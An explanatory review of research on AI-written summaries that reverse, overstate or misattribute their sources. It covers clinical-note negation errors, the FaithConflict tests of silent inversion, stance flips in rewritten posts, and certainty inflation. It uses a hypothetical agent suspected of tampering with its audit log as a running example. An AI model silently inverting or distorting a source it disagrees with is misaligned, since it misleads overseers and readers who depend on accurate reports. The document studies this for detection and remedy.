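# Detecting reversed and distorted meaning in AI-written summaries

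## What counts as reversed or distorted meaning in a summary

In automatic summarisation, a computer program produces a shorter version of a text, which researchers call the source. The source may be a news article, a meeting transcript, a radiology report or the working record of another program. Some programs summarise by copying whole sentences from the source. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually write abstractive summaries, which put the content into new words, merge sentences and leave things out.

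Rewriting opens the way to errors that copying mostly rules out. A program that copies a sentence containing "not" copies the "not" as well. A program that rewrites the sentence can lose it, or turn "may" into "is", or drop the name of the person who made the claim, and the result will still be fluent English that gives the reader no warning. (Copying is not perfectly safe either, since a sentence can mislead once its neighbours are gone.)

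A small invented case shows the damage. An AI agent, that is, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, has come under suspicion of tampering with the log of its own actions. The source is a three-sentence report on the matter:

> (1) The reviewers found no evidence that the agent had altered the audit log. (2) Two of nine sessions could not be recovered, so tampering may have gone unseen. (3) One contractor said the gaps were deliberate.

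Here are three faulty summaries of it:

- Summary A: "The reviewers found evidence that the agent had altered the audit log."
- Summary B: "The agent did not alter the audit log."
- Summary C: "The gaps in the record were deliberate."

Summary A omits the word "no", which reverses the finding. An official who relied on it would shut the agent down based on evidence that nobody has. Summary B presents a search that found nothing as a fact about the agent, so the official would close the case and nobody would look for the two missing sessions. Summary C presents one contractor's allegation as an established fact. Its reader would start looking for a culprit, when the sensible next step is to ask the contractor how they know.

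### Faithful does not mean true

All three summaries are unfaithful. A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. "One contractor said the gaps were deliberate" is a faithful report even if the contractor was lying. If the agent in fact never touched the log, Summary B is true but still unfaithful, because nothing in the source establishes it.

Test designers judge accuracy against the source, even when the source looks wrong. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), a study of models that turn structured data into sentences, uses a grading prompt under which even "X is located in X" earns full marks if the data contain it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply the same standard to summaries. They hold that a summariser should report a controversial claim as written and not quietly correct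 it. They allow the model to add a disclaimer if it is explicit and separate from the summary, so that the reader learns both what the document contains and that the model doubts it.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defends a less strict rule, which allows a summary to add background knowledge if it is correct and improves the summary. In one of the paper's examples, a summary correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gives the year. That addition helps a newspaper reader. But more than 90% of the outside material that systems of the time added was wrong. Someone who reads a summary to judge a record has another reason to want the stricter rule, because they need to know what is in the record, and a correction made without notice hides that.

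### Three routes to an inverted meaning

In a scheme developed by the linguists Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky, every reported event has a source (who vouches for it), a degree of certainty (certain, probable or possible) and a polarity (it happened or it did not). A summary can get any of the three wrong. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme for Hebrew debates.

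A polarity reversal turns an affirmed statement into a denied one, or the other way round. It usually happens when a summary drops or adds a negation, as in Summary A, or uses an antonym, such as "rejected" for "approved".

A certainty shift makes a claim firmer or weaker than it is in the source. It often happens when a summary drops a hedge, a word or phrase such as "may" or "suggests" that limits commitment. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the shift as the certainty a reader would take from the rewritten text minus the certainty of the original, so a positive value means overstatement. In the paper's opening example, a radiology report gives chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation of what the X-ray shows. A model's paraphrase names the disease as the cause, which could lead a clinician to treat it too early. Summary B makes the same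 kind of error when it replaces "found no evidence" with "did not", which removes the doubt but keeps the polarity, since both phrases are negative.

An attribution shift drops or changes the source of a claim. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) gives the example of a company that "said it is phasing out legacy routers". The writer vouches that the company said this, but only the company vouches that the phase-out is happening. Summary C shifts attribution by presenting the contractor's claim as the report writer's own.

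Certainty and attribution overlap. Belem and colleagues count phrases like "according to" among the markers of certainty, and Summary B drops both the reviewers and the doubt. The two are still worth separating because a certainty error is fixed by restoring the hedge, while an attribution error is fixed by restoring the speaker.

A meaning inversion is an error that leaves the reader believing the opposite of what the source supports. Summary A is an inversion for any reader. Whether Summaries B and C are depends on what the reader has to decide. An official deciding whether to close the case needs to know whether anyone has cleared the agent. According to the source, nobody has, but Summary B presents the matter as settled, so it is an inversion for this official. For a reader who wants to know only whether the review went for or against the agent, Summary B is a distortion, because it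 gives the right direction with too much confidence. Summary C is likewise an inversion for anyone who asks whether it is established that somebody removed the sessions on purpose. Writing "tampering probably went unseen" in place of "may have gone unseen", or "a member of staff said" in place of "one contractor said", would be a distortion for nearly everyone, because the reader would still see an open question or an allegation.

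Zahraei and colleagues use a narrower definition. Their "silent inversion" requires a reversal of polarity with no signal to the reader. They put the weakening of "confirmed" to "claims" in a separate category and have no category for claims that grow stronger. The narrow definition makes cases easier to count, since two annotators can apply it without agreeing on who the reader is. It also excludes Summary B, which may be the most dangerous of the three, because Summary A would at least prompt somebody to open the full report.

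### Omission, invention and the three labels of entailment

Omissions and invented content are separate faults from reversed or distorted meaning. An omission leaves out something in the source, while invented content adds something the source does not contain at all, such as "The agent deleted the log at night."

The standard vocabulary for sorting such cases comes from logic. A source entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the source is. It contradicts a statement if the statement must then be false. If neither holds, the statement is neutral. Each has a simple instance in the audit-log report:

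- Entailment: "At least one session is missing."
- Contradiction: "All nine sessions were recovered."
- Neutrality: "The agent had been running for three weeks."

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines faithful and unfaithful sentences using these relations. For a source *D* and a summary sentence *s*, *s* is supported if *D* ⊨ *s* and contradicting if *D* ⊨ ¬*s*. It is fabricated if *D* entails neither, even with outside knowledge added to *D*.

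These labels put two of the three faulty summaries in the same class as the harmless line about three weeks. Summary A contradicts the source. Summary B is neutral, because the reviewers' finding nothing is compatible with both the agent's innocence and tampering in the two lost sessions. Summary C is also neutral, because the contractor may be right. A check that flags only contradictions will therefore miss B and C. Flagging every neutral sentence would catch them, but they would be hard to find among the trivial additions.

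The labels don't cover omissions. If a summary consists of sentence (1) alone, the source entails it, but its reader will probably be as falsely reassured as the reader of Summary B. Researchers therefore usually score completeness separately. In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had an annotator write down the key points that a good summary should contain, then counted how many each summary covered. The choice of key points depends on the user, as Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL-SUMMER*, whereas a false statement is wrong for everybody.

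Some summary sentences can't be clearly labeled faithful or unfaithful. Ding and colleagues discuss a golf article that credits Jack Nicklaus with six green jackets and a summary that credits him with six Masters titles. Whether the article supports the summary depends on knowing that Masters winners receive a green jacket. About 9% of the model-written sentences in their collection needed outside knowledge of this sort. Ambiguous grammar can also make a sentence hard to label. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, give a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The sentence is unfaithful to its source if it means that Trump commented on both, but faithful if it means that Merkel spoke after his comments on climate change and after Brexit itself.

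### How earlier error lists sorted these cases

Researchers first classified summary errors by where the wrong material came from. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They separated intrinsic errors, which misuse material in the source, from extrinsic errors, which add material from outside it. For example, one article named Sadiq Khan as the likely rival of a candidate for mayor of London. One summary made an intrinsic error by calling Khan a former mayor, and another made an extrinsic error by giving the candidate the first name Nigel. The errors in summaries A, B and C would all most naturally count as intrinsic, which puts them in the same category as muddled names and titles.

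A year later, *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) replaced the two classes with seven. Its example of a predicate error is a reversal, in which a summary says the American drug regulator rejected the Ebola vaccine it had approved. But predicate errors also include any other wrong verb, and wrong modality (confusing "may" with "will") shares a class with wrong dates and places. Attribution has no class of its own. Tang and colleagues came closer to the three routes in 2024. In one of their cases, a summary stated as fact a travel pundit's opinion that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves.

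| Error list | Polarity reversal | Certainty shift | Attribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Predicate error | Circumstance error | No class |
| Tang and colleagues | Contradiction | Tense/modality error | Stating opinion as fact |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Changed meaning | Changed meaning | Viewpoint distortion; speaker misattribution |

The older error classes are still used, but not always consistently, so counts by error type are hard to compare across studies. *InFi-Check* (2026) gives the example of a forecast that cinema takings "should still reach" $9 billion, which is rewritten to say that they reached it, and classifies this loss of a hedge as a predicate error. Ramnath and colleagues also consider the stakes. They accept an unattributed statement in the summary of a casual chat but object to it when a bank's customer is talking to the bank's agent.

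### Why counting shared words fails

For years the usual way to score a summary was ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the summary and a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is usually the harmonic mean of the share of the summary that appears in the reference and the share of the reference that appears in the summary.

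Suppose the reference is sentence (1), which has 13 words. Summary A has 12 words, all of which are in the reference. The matching words make up 12/12 of the summary and 12/13 of the reference, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.96 out of 1. ROUGE-2 is 0.87, because ten of the summary's eleven word pairs match. The faithful paraphrase "Nothing the reviewers saw pointed to tampering by the agent" scores far lower than this reversed summary, with 0.35 on ROUGE-1 and 0.19 on ROUGE-2.

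*Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) described how overlap scores can be high for opposite meanings and low for equivalent ones. Newer scores that compare learned representations of words handle paraphrase better but can still miss negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) recounts an experiment in which such scores rated sentences and their negations as highly similar. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE scores had rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.20 with human judgements of faithfulness, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.43 for a model trained to recognise entailment. Overlap scores are also a poor way to evaluate other checks. In question answering, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that they made detectors of false answers look much better than they were.

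### Measuring a checker

A checker is any automatic method that scores or labels summaries for faithfulness. We can describe how useful it will be with three numbers. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 summaries, 50 are faulty.

- The base rate is the share of summaries that are faulty: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of faulty summaries that the checker flags: if it flags 45 of the 50, 90%.
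- Specificity is the share of faithful summaries that it leaves unflagged: if it passes 855 of the 950, 90%.

This checker raises 140 flags, of which only 45 are correct. About two in three flags are false because faithful summaries are much more common than distorted ones. Many studies report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a checker that flags everything scores 50%. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate of distorted summaries, so it doesn't show how many false flags a user will face.

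All these numbers also depend on correctly labelling which summaries are faulty. *Averaging Bias* (2026) re-examined summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five language models all flagged the same sentence or sentences. It found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful, with overstatement and misattribution among the recurring errors. A checker that caught these errors would have scored lower under the original labels.

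Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), in *Trust but Verify*, survey more than 40 studies of how to evaluate faithfulness, and sort the automatic methods into those based on question answering, entailment, graphs and language models. Setting graphs aside and treating claim splitting as a method in its own right gives four families:

- Entailment checks use a model trained to decide whether the source entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the summary.
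- Question-answering checks generate questions from one text, answer them from both, and compare the answers.
- Claim splitting breaks the summary into short single statements and checks each against the source.
- A language-model judge is a general language model that receives the source, the summary and an instruction to decide whether the summary is faithful.

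## How often summaries say the opposite of the source, and why

Measured rates of reversal range from about one sentence in 230, in notes of ordinary medical consultations, to nearly one summary in two. The highest rate comes from a test full of claims that language models reject, such as false health advice and ethnic stereotypes. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model rejects what the source asserts.

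### Negation errors in clinical notes

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors check notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. The team ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare prompts, and collected 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and as a major hallucination if it could also change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

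The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.47% of the total. Of these, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations (sentences that deny a clinically relevant fact), 33 mixed up separate topics and 20 invented a cause. In one major negation, the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot, but the note read "No other significant symptoms."

Negation errors made up 29% of the hallucinations but only 0.43% of all sentences. The average note had 29 sentences, so there was about one negation error for every eight notes. Across all types, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. Asgari and colleagues considered negations the most concerning type. They contradicted what the doctor and patient had said, and most of them appeared in the plan, which lists next steps for colleagues and patients.

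The 0.43% is an average over good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinated sentences in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments, while a structured prompt without the extra step produced nine. A later prompt, which told the model, among other things, to include every important negation, such as "the patient has no fever", produced one major hallucination in 25 notes. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes, and their notes contained slightly more major hallucinations than GPT-4's did with that prompt.

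These results cover a single 2023 version of GPT-4, and all the authors worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product. The consultations were also easy to summarize in one respect, because a fact such as a patient's fever doesn't conflict with any view the model tends to express.

### Documents that a model disagrees with

Zahraei and colleagues built a dataset, FaithConflict, to test how models summarise claims they disagree with. It contains 940 pairs of documents. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions and is 264 words long on average. The two documents in a pair use the same template and differ only in the claim. In one pair, the "confirming" document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, which the models accept, and the "opposing" document concludes that they should sleep on their stomachs. If a model summarises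 the first faithfully and the second unfaithfully, the claim must be the reason.

The pairs cover three kinds of topic. Safety topics (386 pairs) include health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes. Factual and mathematical topics (248 pairs) include harmless errors, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. The other 306 pairs concern contested questions on which the models should hold no firm view, such as whether brain activity fully explains consciousness.

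The team tested 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models at different stages of training. Nineteen came from families that anyone can download, including Llama and Tulu, and the other three were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each had to summarise every document in one sentence. Another language model then sorted the outputs into eight behaviours. On a sample of 100 outputs, its label matched the majority view of five people 99 times. For the claim about infants sleeping on their stomachs, the eight behaviours would look something like this:

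- Faithful: "A study found that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs."
- Transparent disclaimer: the same sentence, followed by a separate note that it contradicts medical advice.
- Hedging: "A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs."
- Editorial labelling: "A study falsely concluded that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs."
- Appended correction: the faithful sentence, followed by "However, infants should sleep on their backs."
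- Interpretive reframing: "This fictional study describes infants sleeping on their stomachs."
- Refusal: "I can't summarise this document."
- Silent inversion: "A study found that infants sleep most safely on their backs."

Only the first two count as faithful. The silent inversion would not harm a parent, since its advice is sound. But a health official looking for dangerous leaflets would read the summary and let the leaflet through.

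The main measure is the gap between the faithfulness rate on confirming documents and the rate on opposing ones. Every model was more faithful to confirming documents. The gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points, for a small Tulu model trained without safety examples, to 32.3 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was faithful to 99.0% of confirming documents and 66.7% of opposing ones.

Models with similar gaps can behave very differently. The table shows, as percentages, how four checkpoints handled the 386 opposing documents on safety topics. The middle column combines hedging, labelling, correction and reframing.

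| Checkpoint | Faithful | Altered in other ways | Refused | Silently inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B before preference training | 90.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B after preference training | 36.3 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 23.9 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 46.6 | 1.3 |

Across all topics, the gap is almost the same for the second Tulu checkpoint (31.2 points) and Claude (32.3 points). Claude mostly refused, which at least sends the reader back to the source, while Tulu reversed the meaning of nearly half the documents without any sign of it.

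### What training and reasoning do to the rate

The two Tulu rows differ by one stage of training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In the second, direct preference optimisation, it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the one marked as better. During the second stage, silent inversion on safety topics rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. In the smaller Tulu-3 8B, silent inversion also rose, from 10.1% to 37.8%.

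Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the pairs teach a model to treat repeating a harmful claim as a much worse mistake than misreporting a document. To test the role of safety examples, they trained their own 8B models with and without them. After preference training, the gap on safety topics was 40.4 points with the safety examples and 32.9 without. Safety examples therefore contribute to the gap, but four-fifths of it remained without them, so the model must learn most of the habit from other training data. The paper's conclusion that safety training is a primary driver of the problem on these topics overstates this result. On factual and mathematical topics, the gap grew from 20.8 to 25.0 points when the safety examples were removed.

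Model size also matters. In the Llama 3.1 family, the overall gap was 7.2 points for the 8B model and 26.1 points for the 70B model, and the rate of silent inversion on safety topics rose from 8.3% to 27.5%. A larger model probably has stronger priors and more often detects that a document conflicts with them.

Reasoning step by step before writing made Llama 3.1 70B's summaries less faithful, widening the gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points, but it also made more of the changes visible. Silent inversion on safety topics fell from 27.5% to 14.0%, as the model hedged or made corrections instead. GPT-4o's rate fell from 14.5% to 6.2%. Many overseers would accept less faithful summaries if more of the changes were visible. Reading the reasoning itself is less helpful, because in 13% of GPT-4o's reasoning texts on opposing documents, the model changed the claim without mentioning it.

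### Real posts

The inversions almost vanished when Zahraei and colleagues replaced the templates with 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Seven models summarised each post under two prompts, and only two of the 4,592 responses were silent inversions. The Tulu models were not among the seven, but that does not explain the drop, because models used in both tests also made fewer inversions. Llama 3.1 70B went from inverting 27.5% of the opposing safety documents to producing one inversion on the posts, and GPT-4o went from 14.5% to none.

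The models were still unfaithful to 37% to 46% of the posts under the plain prompt, mostly through hedging. Zahraei and colleagues' explanation is that people on Reddit assert things less forcefully than a research institution does, so a model softens the claim and is less likely to reverse it. The posts were also far shorter, averaging 38 words. Some of the hedging may not be an error. Writing that a Reddit user "claims" something correctly attributes the claim, but the grading instructions list "claims" as a word that weakens the source.

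The 46.9% figure does not estimate how often summaries go wrong in everyday use. But the result for Reddit posts may be equally unrepresentative of official work, because inspection reports, court judgments and audit findings state their conclusions firmly and in institutional language, as the templates do. The risk would be highest when such a document reaches a conclusion that a model would classify as implausible or offensive.

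### Whether instructions or retraining help

The simplest remedy is to add a few lines telling the model to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgement of its own. Zahraei and colleagues tried this with 15 models, and faithfulness to opposing documents rose by a median of 8.8 points. GPT-4o improved from 78.6% to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3 from 83.2% to 97.0%. In runs without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request), GPT-4o's silent inversions on safety topics fell from 14.8% to 0.3%.

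The instruction did not help every model. The final version of Tulu-3 8B inverted 33.7% of the same documents without the instruction and 34.5% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved overall, but only to 75.5% faithful. Four of the 15 models became less faithful and one stayed the same. Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness fell the most, by 6.6 points, because of how the instruction was worded. Without the instruction, Gemma often restated an offensive claim and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and Gemma's faithfulness on social stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. An instruction that allowed a separate disclaimer might avoid this.

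Retraining Tulu-3 8B narrowed the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The team rebuilt the model's preference pairs so that the better answer was always the faithful summary of an opposing document, then repeated preference training. They did not measure whether the retrained model had become less safe in other respects.

### Stance flips when models rewrite opinions

Models also reverse opinions when asked to polish a text rather than shorten it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's Twitter posts, or to turn short arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. They instructed the models in the system prompt to keep the user's voice and meaning. They then used a set of classifiers to label each text as for or against the topic.

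The table shows how often the stance flipped for two of the nine models, the small open model Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each figure is the percentage of rewrites that flipped, among texts that began on the stated side. The models improved posts on the first three topics and drafted posts on the last two.

| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | Luna: against to for | Luna: for to against |
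|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

These rates are probably too high. The classifiers agreed with human labels on about 87% of the posts and 90% of the arguments, but only 82% of the posts about feminism. Because the sample contained only originals that the classifiers had labelled correctly, any mistake they made about a rewrite counted as a flip. Random mistakes would produce flips in both directions, but most of these flips go one way. A classifier that mistook polite, polished wording for support could still produce that pattern. However, when Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the models an ideological viewpoint in the prompt, the measured lean moved as expected, so the classifiers do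 respond to real changes of opinion.

The views that models express on a topic explain part of the pattern. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model for a statement on each topic and compared its stance with the direction in which the model shifted people's posts, excluding posts whose stance was flipped. The correlation was moderate (0.41). Atheism was an exception, as the models described it favorably when asked directly but tended to shift posts against it.

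These percentages do not apply to summaries, because a summariser has less freedom than a model told to make a post "more engaging". They are relevant to anyone who uses a model to tidy up witness statements or public comments before an official reads them.

### Direction of effect in medical evidence

Reversals are unusually easy to test for in summaries of medical trials, because a treatment either raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Wallace, in *Evaluating AI systems*, describes a check based on this. A program picks out the sentence that states the main finding, labels it as an increase, a decrease or no difference, and does the same for a summary written by experts. If the labels differ, the direction may be wrong. In one example, magnesium sulphate "may reduce" eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, in the first summary and "more than halves the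 risk" in the second. Both count as a decrease, so the check passes the pair despite the difference in certainty.

Comparing labels can also produce false alarms. Wallace presents a study in which a language model turned trial reports into records of the treatment, the comparison, the outcome and the result. In about 12.3% of the records, the model got the first three right but gave the result a different label from the reference. On inspection, the meaning had survived in these records. In some, the model had swapped the treatment and the comparison and flipped the result to match. In others, it had reworded the outcome. For example, in the reference record the diabetes drug canagliflozin significantly decreased body weight, while in the model's record it significantly increased "body weight reduction". A program that counted mismatched labels would have wrongly flagged about one record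 in eight as giving the wrong direction.

Summarizing several trials adds another difficulty, because the trials may disagree, and the correct direction is then the pooled statistical result. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2024), DeYoung, Wallace and two colleagues tested models up to GPT-4 on medical reviews and film reviews. The models' summaries changed too much when the inputs were reordered, and too little when the balance of positive and negative inputs changed. A summary could therefore give the wrong direction even if the model had understood and accepted every trial. The study could not measure direction precisely in the medical reviews, because the tool it used to classify the summaries was weak. Even on summaries written by people, the tool's classification matched the pooled result only 69% of the time. For example, pooled data showed that ibuprofen significantly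 helped children with migraine, but the tool classified the experts' cautious summary as reporting no significant effect.

### Misreading and overriding

A model can reverse a statement because it misreads the source or because it overrides the source's claim. Misreading includes missing a negation and getting its scope wrong (the scope is the part of the sentence the negation applies to). For example, "Not all nine sessions were recovered" leaves open that eight were, but the summary "None of the nine sessions was recovered" applies the negation to every session.

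The evidence for overriding is strong because FaithConflict holds almost everything else constant. GPT-4o silently inverted 8.2% of the opposing documents but only 0.1% of the confirming ones. Tulu-3 70B, after preference training, inverted 23.9% and 1.9%. Misread negation can't easily explain the difference, because the confirming claim is often the one that contains the negation, as in "mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA". If the models were misreading "not", they should have got those documents wrong too. On contested questions, where the models had no firm belief, the average gap was close to zero.

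Further evidence comes from a pattern of activity that Zahraei and colleagues found inside Gemma 3 27B, which separated opposing documents from confirming ones. One end of the pattern was linked to words like "according to", and the other to words like "despite" and "unfortunately". Shifting the model's activity along this line raised its faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 test cases. Removing the pattern altogether in 30 hand-picked cases made 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries faithful.

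The evidence for misreading is more indirect. The best evidence comes from the clinical notes, because a statement that a patient felt hot would not conflict with anything GPT-4 learned in training. But instead of misreading a "not", GPT-4 may have missed the symptom and then ended the list with "No other significant symptoms", which turned the omission into a denial. Asgari and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, and none of the experiments above varied the scope of a negation while keeping the rest of the text the same. Tulu-3 70B may also have misread some documents on contested questions, since it inverted about 6% of both versions. Or some of the claims that the designers expected it to accept may have conflicted with its training.

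Anyone who finds a reversed summary can run a similar comparison by changing the claim in the source to one the model is unlikely to contradict, keeping the rest the same, and asking for the summary again. If the reversal disappears, the model was probably overriding the source, and an instruction to report only what is in the document may be enough to fix it, depending on the model. If the reversal remains, the wording is more likely the problem, and that instruction will probably do little.

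None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Zahraei and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in a follow-up with other output formats, but both returned empty or unusable answers. The trends across the tested models are mixed. Larger models within a family usually overrode their sources more often, which would make the newest models worse. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always made its disagreement visible, and GPT-5.6 Luna flipped opinions on most topics less often than Gemma did. Each new model therefore needs its own test of how often it reverses its sources, preferably on documents it is likely to disagree with.

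## How summaries overstate certainty and lose track of who said what

A summary can keep the direction of a claim and still mislead by making the claim firmer or broader, or by leaving out who made it. Zahraei and colleagues found that models can also weaken claims when they summarise documents they disagree with. In scientific and medical texts, however, most models strengthen claims more often than they weaken them, and whether the model agrees with the claim seems to make little difference.

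### Findings that grow broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their source texts. The sources were 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones. They counted a conclusion as "generalised" if it described a whole category without saying how many members it applies to (as in "parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense where the past tense would limit the claim to the people in the study, or recommended an action.

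One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and made the result of one trial read like advice to doctors.

Peters and Chin-Yee report most results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the number without one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion (odds of 20/80, or 0.25), compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them (65/35, or 1.86). Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 7.4. The paper's figure is 9 because it comes from a regression that also adjusts for the prompt and other settings.

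| Summaries | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, all ten models | The abstracts | 2.0 |
| Abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 70B | The abstracts | 39 |
| Abstracts, ChatGPT-4o | The abstracts | 9 |
| Abstracts, DeepSeek | The abstracts | 3.2 |
| Articles, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek | The articles | 6.7 |
| Articles, the same three models | Summaries by experts | 4.9 |
| Articles, experts | The articles | 1.3 (not significant) |

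Summaries by the three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The experts were writing for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, so the comparison may make people in general look more careful than they are, since others, such as university press offices, have more reason to exaggerate.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. ChatGPT-4o's 65% is just over three times the abstracts' 20%, but the odds ratio is 9. The paper's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 against experts as "nearly five times more likely", which most readers would take to mean a larger difference than there is.

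A more serious problem is that a change from "reduced" to "reduces" may only reflect the habit of writing summaries in the present tense. For the four older models, under every prompt, the number of summaries that introduced a generalised conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense, so tense may account for much of the result. Peters and Chin-Yee also acknowledge that many of the broader claims kept a hedge such as "suggests", so broader claims are not always more certain.

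### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues measured certainty itself. Let *c*(*x*) be the certainty that a text *x* expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original text *x*ₒ and a model's rewrite *x*ₘ, the certainty difference is

δ(*x*ₒ, *x*ₘ) = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ)

For a set *D* of such pairs, the distortion rate is the share in which certainty changed in either direction:

CD(*D*) = (number of pairs in *D* with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (number of pairs in *D*)

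If "tampering may have gone unseen" scores 0.5 for certainty and the rewrite "tampering went unseen" scores 1, the change in certainty (δ) is +0.5. In a set of ten pairs with two such increases, one decrease and seven unchanged scores, the distortion rate is 30%, regardless of the size of each change.

Because *c*(*x*) cannot be measured directly from a text, the team estimated the difference by comparing the two texts. They gave them to a language-model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled "Text A" and "Text B", without indicating which was the original. The judge reasoned about each text and then chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". Such judges can favour a text because of its position, so the team ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped. If the two answers agreed on direction but not on strength, the team used the weaker one. If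 they pointed in opposite directions, the team counted the pair as a tie.

To validate the judge, 129 people rated a total of 240 pairs on the same scale. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 between a typical participant's ratings and the average of the others. The judge therefore predicts a group's average rating at least as well as one person does, but that average is an imprecise standard because the raters agreed so little.

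Belem and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the judge on pairs whose certainty they had controlled. It chose the right direction for 99 of 100 weakened claims and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But it also reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, so some of the shifts in the main results are probably false alarms.

Older classifiers score one text at a time, so a user has to subtract one score from the other to find a shift in certainty. This fails near the top of the scale. One classifier gave a 0.997 probability of being "certain" to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver was important in a disease. When the findings "strongly support" the idea, the probability rose only to 0.999. A second classifier detected weakened claims, with a median change of −1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2, but its median change for strengthened claims was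 just 0.04. GPT-5.4 nano, a much newer model, had the same trouble when it scored texts separately, so the fault is at least partly in scoring without a reference text. A checker that scores texts separately would miss overstatement in particular.

### How often certainty shifts, and in which direction

Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings as paraphrases or as sentences for *The New York Times*. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports or simplified them for patients. The average distortion rate over the four tasks ranged from 30.0% for GPT-5.4 nano to 49.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Rates were highest for news rewriting, at 44% to 75%. The judge that scored the models also found shifts in 23.9% of journalists' versions of the findings, though the journalists had not worked to the same instructions.

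Most of these shifts are slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs the judge put in its "clearly" categories, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%.

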